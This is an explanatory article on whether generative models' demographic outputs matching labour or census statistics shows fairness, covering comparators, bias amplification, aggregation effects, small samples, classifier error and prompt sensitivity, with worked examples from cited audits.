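# Matching real-world statistics as evidence of fairness in generative models

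## Outputs, reference statistics and what counts as a match

Researchers often judge whether a generative model treats demographic groups fairly by comparing its outputs with official statistics. A generative model produces text, images or other content by sampling from a distribution learned from data. A user who asks for a picture of a nurse, or a short story about a chief executive, usually doesn't specify the person's gender or race, so the model has to fill them in. Researchers repeat such a request many times, count who appears, and compare each group's share with official figures for people who hold the job. Some readers take a close match as a sign that the model is fair. Others reply that who holds a job today doesn't determine who ought to appear in a picture of it.

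An open prompt names a role or a scene and leaves gender, race and similar attributes to the model. The answers vary because the model generates them partly at random. A language model writes piece by piece and draws each piece at random, with some likelier than others, so a story about an executive may use "she" one time and "he" the next. An image model starts from random noise and refines it into a picture, and different noise gives a different face. Measuring the output distribution, meaning the share of each demographic group among outputs for the same prompt, therefore requires many outputs. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for a profile of a worker in each of 41 US occupations, 10,000 times per occupation for three of the models and 1,000 times for the fourth. They made each request in a fresh session so that earlier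 answers could not influence later ones.

Outputs for a generic request have to be counted, rather than checked one by one, because there is no right answer to check each one against. A request for the chief executive of a named company does have a right answer, and a model that returns a man when a woman runs the company has made a mistake. But when the request is for "a CEO", the person is invented and has no true gender or race for the model to get wrong, so no single output is an error, as Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Should Be Generated?*. If a thousand requests for an engineer produce no women, that absence is still a fact about the model, even though none of the individual outputs is a mistake.

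### References, targets and distances

A reference distribution records the shares of different groups in a real population, such as the workers in an occupation or the residents of a country. For American jobs, the usual source is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the gender and ethnic make-up of several hundred occupations from a household survey. A target distribution consists of the shares that outputs should have for a stated use. The same numbers can fill both roles, but adopting a reference distribution as a target requires a reason beyond its accuracy. Zheng and colleagues use the word "comparator" for any distribution that an evaluator compares with the outputs, whether or not anyone has defended it as a target. The term includes equal shares for every group, which do not describe any actual population.

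With two groups, the simplest measure of distance is the difference in shares. Let *q* be the share of women among the outputs and *p* their share under the comparator. The gap is *q* − *p*: positive if the outputs contain more women than the comparator, negative if they contain fewer. With more than two groups, a common generalisation is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all groups:

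TV(*q*, *P*) = ½ Σ |*q*(*a*) − *P*(*a*)|

It equals the share of outputs that would have to change group for the two distributions to match exactly. With two groups, it is the absolute difference between either group's share in one distribution and its share in the other.

A match is an output distribution within a stated tolerance of a reference distribution. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) tested two image generators on 43 occupations and counted those in which the share of women came within 5% of the labour statistics. DALL-E 2 met this tolerance for eight occupations and Stable Diffusion for seven. With the same images, a looser tolerance could have raised these counts but not lowered them.

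Whether a model matches the reference also depends on the number of outputs. Suppose a model's long-run share of women is exactly 33%, the reference is also 33%, and the tolerance is five percentage points. In a batch of 30 outputs, only 9, 10 or 11 women would count as a match, and more than half of all batches would fall outside that range by chance. With 10,000 outputs, the same model would match almost every time. The result from a small batch, whether or not it is a match, may therefore be due to chance.

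### The chief executive example

Zheng and colleagues asked six language models (among them GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to create a character who is a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Chance does not explain this, even though the batches are small, because a model that produced women half the time would produce 23 or more out of 30 in fewer than three batches in a thousand.

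Whether that is a success or a failure depends on which of at least three figures it is compared with. Women make up 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and would make up 50.0% under a rule of equal shares. One could also hold that no distribution is the right standard for an invented executive, in which case there is no gap to compute. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the lowest and highest of the six models, and for two imaginary models added for contrast.

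| Share of women among outputs | Against current chief executives (33.0%) | Against residents (49.8%) | Against equal shares (50.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (imaginary) | 0 | −17 | −17 |
| 50% (imaginary) | +17 | 0 | 0 |
| 77% (lowest observed) | +44 | +27 | +27 |
| 100% (highest observed) | +67 | +50 | +50 |

Which imaginary model does better depends on the comparator. The first matches the workforce exactly but substantially underrepresents women by the other two comparators, while the second is balanced by those two but overstates women's presence in the job by half. Each model's outputs are the same in every comparison. All three comparators show the real models overrepresenting women, but they differ on how much. With a generous tolerance of 30 points, the one of the six with the lowest share of women would pass against residents and fail against current chief executives. Someone who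 rejects all three comparators would record no failure of proportion anywhere in the table.

Whether outputs lie closer to the occupational figures or to the resident population can also depend on the job. If a batch of nurses and a batch of engineers are both all women, the nurses lie much closer to the occupational figures, while the engineers lie much closer to the resident population. Zheng and colleagues use this example to make the point that an occupational comparator changes which patterns count as expected for each role, even though the outputs stay the same.

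Considering only gender also understates the problem, because resident shares and equal shares are nearly the same for gender but far apart for race. The US census distribution that Zheng and colleagues use has eight racial categories, from 57.8% for non-Hispanic white residents to 0.2% for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, whereas equal shares would give each category 12.5%. The total variation distance between these two distributions is about 52 points so, by the triangle inequality, any model's outputs must be at least 26 points from one or the other, however its developers train it.

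### Where the comparison came from

Checking pictures against labour statistics is older than generative models. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared the share of women in Google image search results for 45 occupations with the share of women in the workforce. Langston (2015) reported for the University of Washington that women made up 11% of the top hundred results for "CEO", when 27% of American chief executives were women. Across all the occupations, the shortfall was slight. By Naik and Nushi's summary, a job with equal numbers of men and women would show about 45% women in the results.

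Kay and colleagues described three patterns that search results might follow, only one of which matches workforce statistics: a "reality" model that mirrors the workforce, a "stereotype" model that exaggerates its skew, and a "balanced" model that evens the groups out. Sean Munson, one of the researchers, did not insist on any of them. He told the University of Washington's news office that designers "may come to a range of conclusions" and that he wanted them to be "making conscious choices" (*Who's a CEO?*, 2015).

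Researchers then applied the method to generative models. Naik and Nushi compared labour statistics, image search results and generated images for the same job, and found almost no women among DALL-E 2's chief executives. For text, Kirk, Jun and colleagues compared the language model GPT-2 with US labour data in *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), and asked whether such models should "reflect or correct for existing inequalities". Relative to the workforce, women were under-represented among chief executives by 16 percentage points in the old image searches, but by 2026 they were over-represented by at least 44 points in the six language models. These figures don't form a single trend, because the first describes search results and the second describes written characters. Van der Linden and colleagues, who generated more than 1.5 million worker profiles, still measured them against Bureau of Labor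 Statistics figures, but called those figures a "descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal".

### The inference and its two senses of "bias"

Some people do not separate the baseline from the ideal, and there is a serious argument for treating agreement with the statistics as enough to show fairness. When a model is asked for a thousand chief executives, about a third are women, as are about a third of actual chief executives. The outputs therefore neither add to the imbalance nor hide it. The imbalance existed before anyone built the model, so people who object to it should direct their objection at company boards. On this view, bias means distortion, and a model that shows the world as it is is therefore not biased.

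The argument is attractive partly because an outside body collected the figures for other purposes, so a developer cannot easily adjust them to make a product look better, and anyone can repeat the check. The standard also catches errors in both directions. It counts against DALL-E 2 for leaving women out and against the six language models for producing almost only women. A defender can add that the alternatives require somebody to decide what the shares should be, and that the developers of a widely used model are a doubtful choice to decide this.

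The argument requires "biased" to mean the same thing throughout, but the word has more than one meaning. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. Deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population, is a statistical bias, and deviation from a moral norm is a moral bias. The same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the labour statistics they cite as an illustration, women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the general population. Whether either involves a moral bias depends on how the numbers arose and on the right moral baseline, and the shares alone don't establish either of these.

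The statistical and moral standards for bias can even conflict. Danks and London describe an algorithm that will help allocate healthcare and so influence the makeup of the future population. If the present distribution is unjust, its developers might deliberately train it on data that depart from the facts, introducing statistical bias to avoid moral bias.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between uses of "biased" that condemn and uses that do not. A coin that lands heads too often is biased, but Antony (2022) observes that there is nothing wrong with such a coin. In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) treats the biased coin and the biased judge as systematic departures from a norm or standard of correctness, but holds that only the pejorative sense, which applies to the judge, carries a criticism. According to Kishore's (2024) review of the book, the norms behind that criticism must be genuine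 rather than merely conventional or statistical. Refusing passengers because they are Black women violates such a norm. Writing a higher proportion of female executives than the labour market contains violates one only if invented executives should reflect the labour market, which is the point in dispute.

A review of Kelly's *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that a referee who misapplies a rule in the same way to both teams departs systematically from the rules of basketball, yet seems incompetent rather than biased. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* argues against positing a separate non-pejorative sense of "bias", while Kelly's *In defense of bias* (2025) resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Neither position helps the argument from matching, because agreement with the labour statistics is not enough to show the absence of bias in the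 pejorative sense, even if it does so in a neutral one.

The last sentence of the argument moves from a statistical claim to a moral one. "This model shows the world as it is" means that the outputs do not deviate from one statistical standard, while "It is not biased" is meant to clear the model by a moral standard. The statistical finding is still relevant, because morally important bias can result from statistical bias, as Stinson (2025) shows in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*. A model that leaves women out of a job they commonly hold is an obvious candidate. But to infer that a model has no moral bias because it has no statistical bias, we need the further premise that the reference is also the target, meaning that for the use in question, outputs ought to have the same shares as current job-holders.

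The statistical part of the argument is also weaker than it sounds, because whether a model's outputs match the world depends on which population they are compared with. A model that depicts one-third of chief executives as women is unbiased relative to the people who hold that job but biased relative to the resident population. Both populations are real and have good official figures, so appealing to "the world as it is" doesn't settle which one to use. Choosing the workforce means interpreting a request for "a CEO" as a request for a typical current CEO rather than for any member of the public imagined in the role.

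## Amplification of bias, and what a match rules out

If a model's outputs match labour statistics, they don't exaggerate the imbalance that the statistics record, though the model may still be morally biased. Such exaggeration, which researchers call bias amplification, is one of the most common complaints about image generators. For example, women hold about a fifth of American programming jobs, but several image models generate almost no female programmers.

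### Amplification, attenuation and reversal

Bias amplification means that outputs are more skewed than a named reference, in the same direction. With *q* and *p* as before, but in per cent, let *s* be +1 if women are the majority under the reference and −1 if they are the minority. The amplification is then

*A* = *s*(*q* − *p*)

A positive value means the group already in the majority has grown. If *A* is within the stated tolerance of zero, the outputs match the reference. If *A* is negative by more than the tolerance, the majority has shrunk. The change is attenuation if that group is still the majority and reversal if the other group has overtaken it.

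Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators. They made 100 images per occupation with each version and compared them with US labour statistics. With a tolerance of five points, version 2.1 alone produced all four outcomes:

| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Women in the images | *q* − *p* | *A* | Outcome |
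|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 22% | 2% | −20 | +20 | Amplification |
| Firefighter | 8% | 6% | −2 | +2 | Match |
| Nurse | 87% | 59% | −28 | −28 | Attenuation |
| Teacher | 74% | 17% | −57 | −57 | Reversal |

Gupta and Brown report *q* − *p* and call it the "amplification gap", which obscures the difference between these outcomes. In version 1.5, the gap was −22 points for both programmers and nurses, although the images exaggerated the male majority among programmers and eroded the female majority among nurses. Across the four versions, 57.6% of the images for ten historically female occupations showed men. These models consistently overrepresent men, which is different from exaggerating stereotypes. The two tendencies look the same in jobs that men dominate, so they can be told apart only in jobs that women dominate.

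The sign of *A* depends on which group has the majority under the reference, so it means little when the reference is nearly even. In Gupta and Brown's figures, women make up 48% of American scientists but 1% to 18% of the scientists shown by the four versions. That counts as amplification, but if women were 52% of scientists, the same images would count as a reversal. If the reference is equal shares, there is no majority to exaggerate, so no output can count as amplification. The six language models that wrote mostly female chief executives reversed the skew of the current workforce.

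*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure before today's image generators existed, for systems that label existing content. It found that models trained on a gender-biased collection amplified its bias. The measure is appealing partly because nobody has to decide what the right shares are. According to the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a model that assigns a label to men and women at different rates amplifies bias only if those rates differ from the ones in its training data. Removing amplification can therefore only bring a model back to the skew of its reference.

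One refinement of the measure in *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) is to judge the direction of a skew against a group's overall share rather than against 50%. Suppose women are 40% of a workforce and 48% of its pharmacists. Women are then overrepresented among pharmacists, even though most pharmacists are men, and a model that shows 44% of pharmacists as women weakens this association. By the formula above, the same model would amplify the male majority by four points.

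Their other refinement separates two questions that a single number can confuse. *DPA* (2024) sets out their formula, which can be adapted to generated people. For a group *a* and a job *t*, with *P* for the reference and *P̂* for the outputs, the change is one of these:

- Δ = *P̂*(*a* | *t*) − *P*(*a* | *t*), the change in the group's share of the job
- Δ = *P̂*(*t* | *a*) − *P*(*t* | *a*), the change in how often members of the group have the job

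Δ keeps its sign if *a* and *t* occur together in the reference more often than they would by chance, and otherwise its sign flips. The measure averages these signed values over all pairs of groups and jobs, so amplification in some jobs can cancel attenuation in others.

### Training data or the workforce

Zhao and colleagues compared models with their training data, whereas an audit based on labour statistics compares them with the actual workforce. A model can amplify the skew of one without amplifying the skew of the other. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) give an example in which women made up 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion generated, but 25% of those in the training images whose captions mention engineers. By Gupta and Brown's figures, 16% of actual American engineers are women. The outputs therefore underrepresented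 women by 15 percentage points relative to the training images and 6 relative to the workforce.

Changing one number at a time shows that a model can amplify the skew of its training images without amplifying the skew of the workforce, and vice versa. If the model had generated 16% women, it would have matched the workforce but still amplified the skew of its training images by 9 points. If instead the training images had contained 10% women, the actual outputs would have matched them but amplified the skew of the workforce by 6 points.

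Amplification relative to the training data is puzzling, because a model is trained to fit its data, including any skew. Seshadri and colleagues used four short prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt for each of 62 occupations. They compared these with 500 training images per occupation, chosen at random from images whose captions named the occupation. An automatic classifier assigned a gender to the people in both sets. Excluding occupations whose skew reversed between the training and generated images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew of its training images by 12.57 points on average.

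Much of this amplification came from the choice of captions. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, and people seem to mention it more when it is unexpected. Captions identified the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The training images for "mechanic" therefore included many that the model had learned to associate with "female mechanic", a phrase the prompts didn't use. The captions also used some words in a different sense. "President" could refer to the head of a company or a local business association, while the model usually drew a head of state.

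Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts:

| Texts compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Short prompts, all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts, captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts, captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts, similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
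| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Choosing comparable captions removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification, and using identical texts removed nearly all of it. The second result makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because many captions state the gender and the model followed them about 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state gender, the amplification was 2.05 points. The correction was also less effective for some prompts. With "a portrait photo of" an occupation, 8.72 points of amplification remained after both filters.

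The finding helps explain the cause of the skew more than its size. People do type short prompts without gender words, and someone who asked this model for an engineer got a woman about one time in ten, whichever captions explain it. A developer who knows the cause may be able to fix it, for instance by rewriting captions to resemble real requests, but until then the outputs remain just as far from workforce statistics. Seshadri and colleagues accordingly treat comparing outputs with training data and comparing them with the world as answers to different questions. The first comparison requires access to the training set, which companies rarely publish for proprietary models, so outside auditors usually have to make the second.

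### Matching each job while narrowing the choice of jobs

Kirk and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 shows why Wang and Russakovsky's two directions need separate attention. They collected 396,000 completions of sentences such as "The woman works as a ...", varying the person's gender along with ethnicity, religion, sexuality, political affiliation or name. The model therefore had to supply a job for a given gender, rather than a gender for a given job, as when a model is asked for "a nurse". To estimate the share of women in each job, they weighted the completions by each group's actual share of the US workforce. They could compare 44 of the model's 50 most frequent jobs with official figures.

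Most of GPT-2's estimates were close to the official shares. Those that differed were mostly closer to parity, so overall the model showed less gender segregation than American jobs actually have. In jobs with less than 25% women, its share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points above the official share, and in jobs with more than 75% women, it was 6.5 points below. There were exceptions, such as bus drivers and social workers. Compared with the official shares, GPT-2 under-represented women among bus drivers and over-represented them among social workers.

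The same completions gave women a much narrower range of jobs than men. Eight jobs accounted for half of the outputs for women, compared with sixteen for men. The five most common jobs made up 41% of the outputs for women, while the five most common jobs among American women account for 17% of those women. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. GPT-2 assigned nursing to 11% of women, compared with about 4% in reality.

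These results are compatible because a model can assign a job too often to both men and women. Suppose a workforce has equal numbers of men and women, and 4% of the women and 0.5% of the men are nurses. Women are then 89% of nurses. If a model portrays 12% of women and 1.5% of men as nurses, women are still 89% of its nurses. The model matches the real share of nurses who are women, but it triples the chance that a woman is a nurse. An audit that asks for "a nurse" can't detect this, because the prompt already specifies the job.

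### Audits of image models

Early audits of image generators found severe amplification of bias. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reported that ordinary prompts produced stereotypes, which persisted even when users asked for counter-examples or developers added safeguards. According to Gupta and Brown's summary, *Stable Bias* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) covered 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the images. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) reported that only about 3% of Stable Diffusion's images of judges showed women, although 34% of American judges were women.

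Naik and Nushi found errors in both directions on gender. Stable Diffusion showed too few women as bartenders but too many as pilots and police officers. DALL-E 2 showed no Black workers in 72% of the occupations tested, and Stable Diffusion showed none in 37%.

Later models still amplify gender skews, particularly in jobs that men dominate. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) compared images from five open models with US statistics for 365 occupations. Depending on the model, the images overstated the majority in 79% to 88% of male-majority occupations, but in only 41% to 63% of female-majority ones. These figures count any increase, however small, so they measure how often the models amplified a skew, not by how much.

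*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in commercial systems, using one image per model for each of 75 occupations. Like Stable Diffusion, the models overrepresented men. In stereotypically male jobs, men made up 93.0% of the images and 81.1% of American workers. The figures were 68.3% and 49.8% in jobs without a strong stereotype, and 22.5% and 17.0% in stereotypically female jobs. The extra men in stereotypically female jobs are a sign that the models weakened that stereotype, although Contreras describes the models as amplifying stereotypes in both male and female jobs.

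That pattern is not universal. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Google's Imagen 4 generated five women among ten chief executives and none among ten software engineers, although chance can strongly affect results from batches this small. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested two newer commercial models with four generic prompts, including "a person" and "someone", and generated 1,600 images with each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 93.7% women, while GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men. Balestri did not compare the results with population statistics, but neither model comes near the almost even split among US residents. Both models also overrepresented white people. The classifier labeled about 96% of the people they generated as white, whereas non-Hispanic white people are 57.8% of US residents.

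With more than two groups, a total distance measures how large a mismatch is, but not which groups are over- or underrepresented. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared three models with US census data. They used 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 images per prompt. The average total variation distance was 31 points for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 45 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

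The distances alone do not show which groups a model over- or under-represented. Flux and Imagen over-represented white people, Stable Diffusion under-represented them, and all three under-represented Black people. Whether a shortage of Black people counts as amplification depends on the prompt. When the prompt names a mostly white occupation, the shortage can enlarge the white majority, but when it names a mostly Black city, the shortage shrinks or reverses the Black majority. For the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, the match was close, with a distance below 10 points in every model. Mucher and colleagues still do not recommend demographic accuracy as the benchmark, and leave the choice to the institutions that use their audit.

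### What a match rules out

If *q* is within five points of *p*, then *A* must lie between −5 and +5. A match therefore rules out amplification or attenuation beyond the tolerance, but only relative to that reference, for those prompts, and at the level of aggregation the evaluator used. Chance and classifier mistakes can still make a match look better or worse than it is.

The choice of reference matters because, as with the engineers, the same outputs can match the training data and still amplify the skew of the workforce. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also shift the shares considerably. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, 9.4% of the images showed women for the prompt "a portrait photo of an attorney", compared with 65.1% for "a photo of an attorney at work", so a match on one prompt would have been little evidence of a match on the other.

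Aggregation can hide amplification even when an evaluator tests every relevant prompt. Suppose a health service has two equally common medical specialties, one with 20% women and the other with 60%. A model generates equal numbers of doctors in each:

| | Women in the workforce | Women in the outputs | *q* − *p* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialty with fewer women | 20% | 0% | −20 | +20 |
| Specialty with more women | 60% | 80% | +20 | +20 |
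| Both together | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The total matches exactly, although the model shows no women in one specialty and half the real share of men in the other. In general, the overall gap is the weighted average of the gaps in the parts, Σ *w*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the share of people in part *i*, so a shortage of women in one part cancels an equal surplus in another. Averaging the absolute gaps |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| instead would give 20 points here rather than zero.

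Something close to this happened in Contreras's audit. Men made up 46.7% of the people generated by Runway's Gen-4 and 48.6% of those generated by Amazon's Nova Canvas. US labour data imply about 49% for the same set of jobs, so both models matched the overall workforce share within a tolerance of five points. But Gen-4 showed 96% men in stereotypically male jobs and 4% in stereotypically female ones, compared with workforce averages of about 81% and 17%. The figures for Nova Canvas were 64% and 37.5%. Gen-4 therefore amplified the skew in both groups of jobs, while Nova Canvas reduced it, though the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because each group had 25 images or fewer.

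Pooling different wordings can have the same effect. In Balestri's results for GPT Image 1.5, women were about 36% of the people generated for "a person" and 72.5% of those generated for "someone". When the two prompts are combined, 54% of the people are women, which is less than five points from women's share of US residents, although each prompt alone is more than ten points away.

Checking each specialty separately would reveal the model's errors in the medical example, but errors could still cancel out in the same way within a specialty. A specialty could have the right share of women overall while all its senior doctors were men. A model could also match the share in every specialty and still get the total wrong, because when the prompt is just "a doctor", the model also chooses the specialty. If it showed exactly 20% and 60% women in the two specialties, but chose the one with fewer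 women nine times out of ten, only 24% of its doctors would be women, when the true share is 40%.

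## Measurement errors in the outputs and in the statistics

Both numbers in a comparison with labour statistics are estimates. Evaluators estimate *q*, the long-run share of women in a model's outputs, from a limited batch of outputs, and often use software to guess each person's gender. The reference share *p* usually comes from a survey that covers some kinds of work better than others. An error in either number can make the two appear to match when they don't, or hide a real match.

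### Small batches

Suppose someone asks a model for 30 American chief executives and gets 10 women. That share, 33.3%, is almost exactly the workforce figure of 33.0%. But the 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true long-run share in about 95% of such exercises, runs from roughly 19% to 51%. The result is therefore consistent with a model that matches the workforce, but also with one that produces equal shares or matches the 49.8% of US residents who are women.

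An evaluator who finds women in 10 of 30 outputs could truthfully report "no significant difference" from the labour statistics. That result is easier to get with fewer outputs, because the confidence interval is wider and contains many possible reference values. A better test is whether the whole interval lies within the tolerance. Passing that test with a tolerance of five percentage points around 33% requires about 340 outputs, even if exactly 33% of them show women. A tolerance of one point requires about 8,500.

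Gupta and Brown generated 100 images per job with each model, which gives a margin of error of up to 9.8 percentage points. Most of the gaps they reported are much larger than that. The sample is also large enough to support the match they found for firefighters, where women made up 6% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images and 8% of the workforce. The confidence interval for the images runs from about 3% to 12%, nearly all of it within five points of the workforce figure.

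### Misread faces

Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, so evaluators usually leave it to a classifier. Let *α* be the probability that the classifier labels a woman correctly and *β* the probability that it labels a man correctly. The share of women it reports will on average be

*q*ᵣ = *αq* + (1 − *β*)(1 − *q*)

If a gender classifier is right 90% of the time for each gender, it will report a true share of about 29% women as 33%. In every 100 people, it mistakes about 3 women for men and about 7 men for women, because there are more men to misclassify. Such errors move the reported share towards 50%, most strongly when one gender is rare. A model that never drew a female firefighter would appear to draw 10% of its firefighters as women, and so would seem to match the workforce.

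An evaluator who knows *α* and *β* can solve the equation for the true share:

*q* = (*q*ᵣ − (1 − *β*)) / (*α* + *β* − 1)

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, built a correction on this formula. To test it on images of known make-up, they paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. The hand labels showed that 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2, were women. A classifier that was right for 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men estimated the share at 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%. The error, as a fraction of the true share, fell from 4.98% to 0.62%.

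With a weaker classifier, which was right for 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, the share of women was 53.2% before correction and 63.6% after. An evaluator who skipped the correction and allowed a tolerance of five points would have concluded that the generator produced equal shares of women and men, when it produced nearly two women for every man. Teo and colleagues also point out that an earlier method for making generators fairer had reported an improvement of 2.35%, which is less than the error of even their best classifier on the same attribute.

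The correction requires separate accuracy figures for women and men, measured on images like the ones in the audit. Teo and colleagues measured theirs on real photographs and found them close enough to the figures for generated images. The correction also widens the interval, because it divides by a number below one. If the classifier in the chief executive example is right 90% of the time, the range of 19% to 51% becomes 12% to 52%.

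Accuracy figures are often uncertain themselves. When Gupta and Brown checked their classifier, one of them labelled 50 images and agreed with it on 48, or 96%. With a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%, and one overall figure doesn't give the accuracy for each gender. Gupta and Brown acknowledge the weakness but reply that 76.4% of their images showed men, and that only an implausibly large error, always in the same direction, could explain so large a departure from half. This is a good defence of a finding that the gap is large. An error of a few percentage points can still be enough to overturn a claim that outputs match a real-world statistic, because that claim requires the gap to be small.

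### Prompts that reverse the verdict

A result for one wording may not hold for another, as with the two attorney prompts. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the choice of prompts could change an audit's conclusion about one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked it to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four jobs, using four families of prompts: job applications, stories, workplace incidents and human resources memos. They counted how many of the 3,200 generated texts contained any word from a list of stereotypes, such as "submissive" or "aggressive". An auditor might flag any group for which more than 5% of the texts contain such a word.

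| Group | Stories | Memos |
|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| Muslim men | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Christian women | 18.5% | 3.5% |
| Muslim women | 13.5% | 1.0% |

The stories produced a flag for every group, and the memos produced none. Genre may explain part of the difference, because the list also includes "quiet" and "emotional", which are ordinary words in fiction. Chance also matters, because the 4.0% for Muslim men represents eight memos out of 200, and a few more would have led to a flag. When the researchers kept the prompts fixed and repeated only the random sampling, the rate for the worst-affected group still varied between 9.4% and 12.5%.

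This experiment doesn't measure each group's share of the outputs, because its prompts named the person's group and it counted words. Shares can be just as sensitive to a prompt's wording. In Teo and colleagues' hand-labelled images from Stable Diffusion, women were 22.6% of the faces for "one person" and 54.8% for "a person". With a tolerance of five points, the images for "a person" match equal shares, while those for "one person" miss by 27 points.

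The type of task also matters. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with a survey of 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The survey asked who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. The models' answers to the same question broadly matched the respondents' answers. When asked for a film, podcast or other media about someone doing the task, the models made the main character a man more often than those answers implied. On a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women), the average shift was 0.72 towards men. Outside the US, the shift was much smaller in English than in Hindi, Swahili or Yoruba. A model could therefore describe a workforce correctly when asked in English and still misrepresent it in a Hindi film script.

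### Outputs missing from the count

Some outputs have no gender to count, because the model refused the request, wrote about a group or never used a pronoun. Suppose a third of chief executives are women, and 100 requests for a chief executive yield 20 women, 40 men and 40 characters whose gender the text doesn't state. An evaluator who drops the last 40 finds that a third of the rest are women, which matches the workforce, even though only 20% of the requests produced a recognisable woman.

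Zheng and colleagues report two numbers, the proportion of outputs they could categorize and each group's share of those outputs. They point out that a score based only on the shares would rank two models equally even if one left the attribute unstated far more often. When they told models to state each character's race, religion and sexual orientation, they could categorize at least about 77% of the outputs in 95% of the cases they examined. Even with these instructions, they could categorize only one of 30 outputs in the worst case, so each group's share could only be 0% or 100%.

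Kazemi and colleagues gave such outputs a score of zero, halfway between −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, to avoid exaggerating the male skew of models that often leave gender unstated. In the example above, the average is then −0.40, compared with −0.67 if the evaluator drops these outputs. But zero is also the average for an even split, so a model that refused every request would look perfectly balanced by this measure. The safest practice is to publish the counts of women, men, unstated cases and refusals, so that readers can calculate the average either way.

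Refusals also matter in themselves, because the user gets nothing when a model refuses. Vladimirova and colleagues cite evidence that refusal rates differ by the gender, nationality and religion mentioned in prompts, and they object to audits that discard refusals as missing data. In their test of Qwen, the refusal rate was at most 0.125% for every group, so discarding refusals would have made almost no difference.

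### Work that official statistics miss

Occupational statistics mostly describe paid jobs, and cover formal employment best. Kirk and colleagues note that they miss much of the work women do at home or in the informal economy. For example, the statistics include no figure for people who care for an elderly parent without pay, though a user may well ask for a picture of someone doing so. For such tasks, Kazemi and colleagues had to check their survey against separate studies of who does what in the household.

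Informal paid work is harder to handle, because official figures may exist but be wrong. Across 12 occupations, the American answers in Kazemi and colleagues' survey had a correlation of 0.95 with US labour statistics. In India the correlation was only 0.42, but it was 0.89 for the five formal occupations, such as doctor and secretary, so most of the disagreement was about informal work. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to official surveys undercounting women, which earlier research has documented. The comparison alone can't establish this, because their survey recorded the impressions of people they recruited through Facebook advertisements, and those impressions could also be wrong.

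An undercount in official statistics can make a large gap look like a match. Suppose half of a city's street vendors are women, but the official survey misses half of the women and none of the men. It then records women as 33% of vendors. If women are 29% of the vendors in a model's outputs and the classifier from the earlier example measures 33%, the reported gap is zero even though the actual gap is 21 points.

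### Job titles, countries and dates

The words in a prompt don't always correspond to a statistical category. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown had to combine janitors, about 29% of whom are women, with maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are women, which gave a weighted average of 46%. If a model drew only janitors and made 46% of them women, it would match this average but overstate the share of women among janitors by 17 points. The models they tested drew 8% to 20% women, which is below both 46% and 29%.

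"Scientist" has the same problem. The official category is 48% women, but it includes physicists, who are about 20% women, and psychologists, who are about 75%. "Babysitter" has no category of its own, so Gupta and Brown used childcare workers instead.

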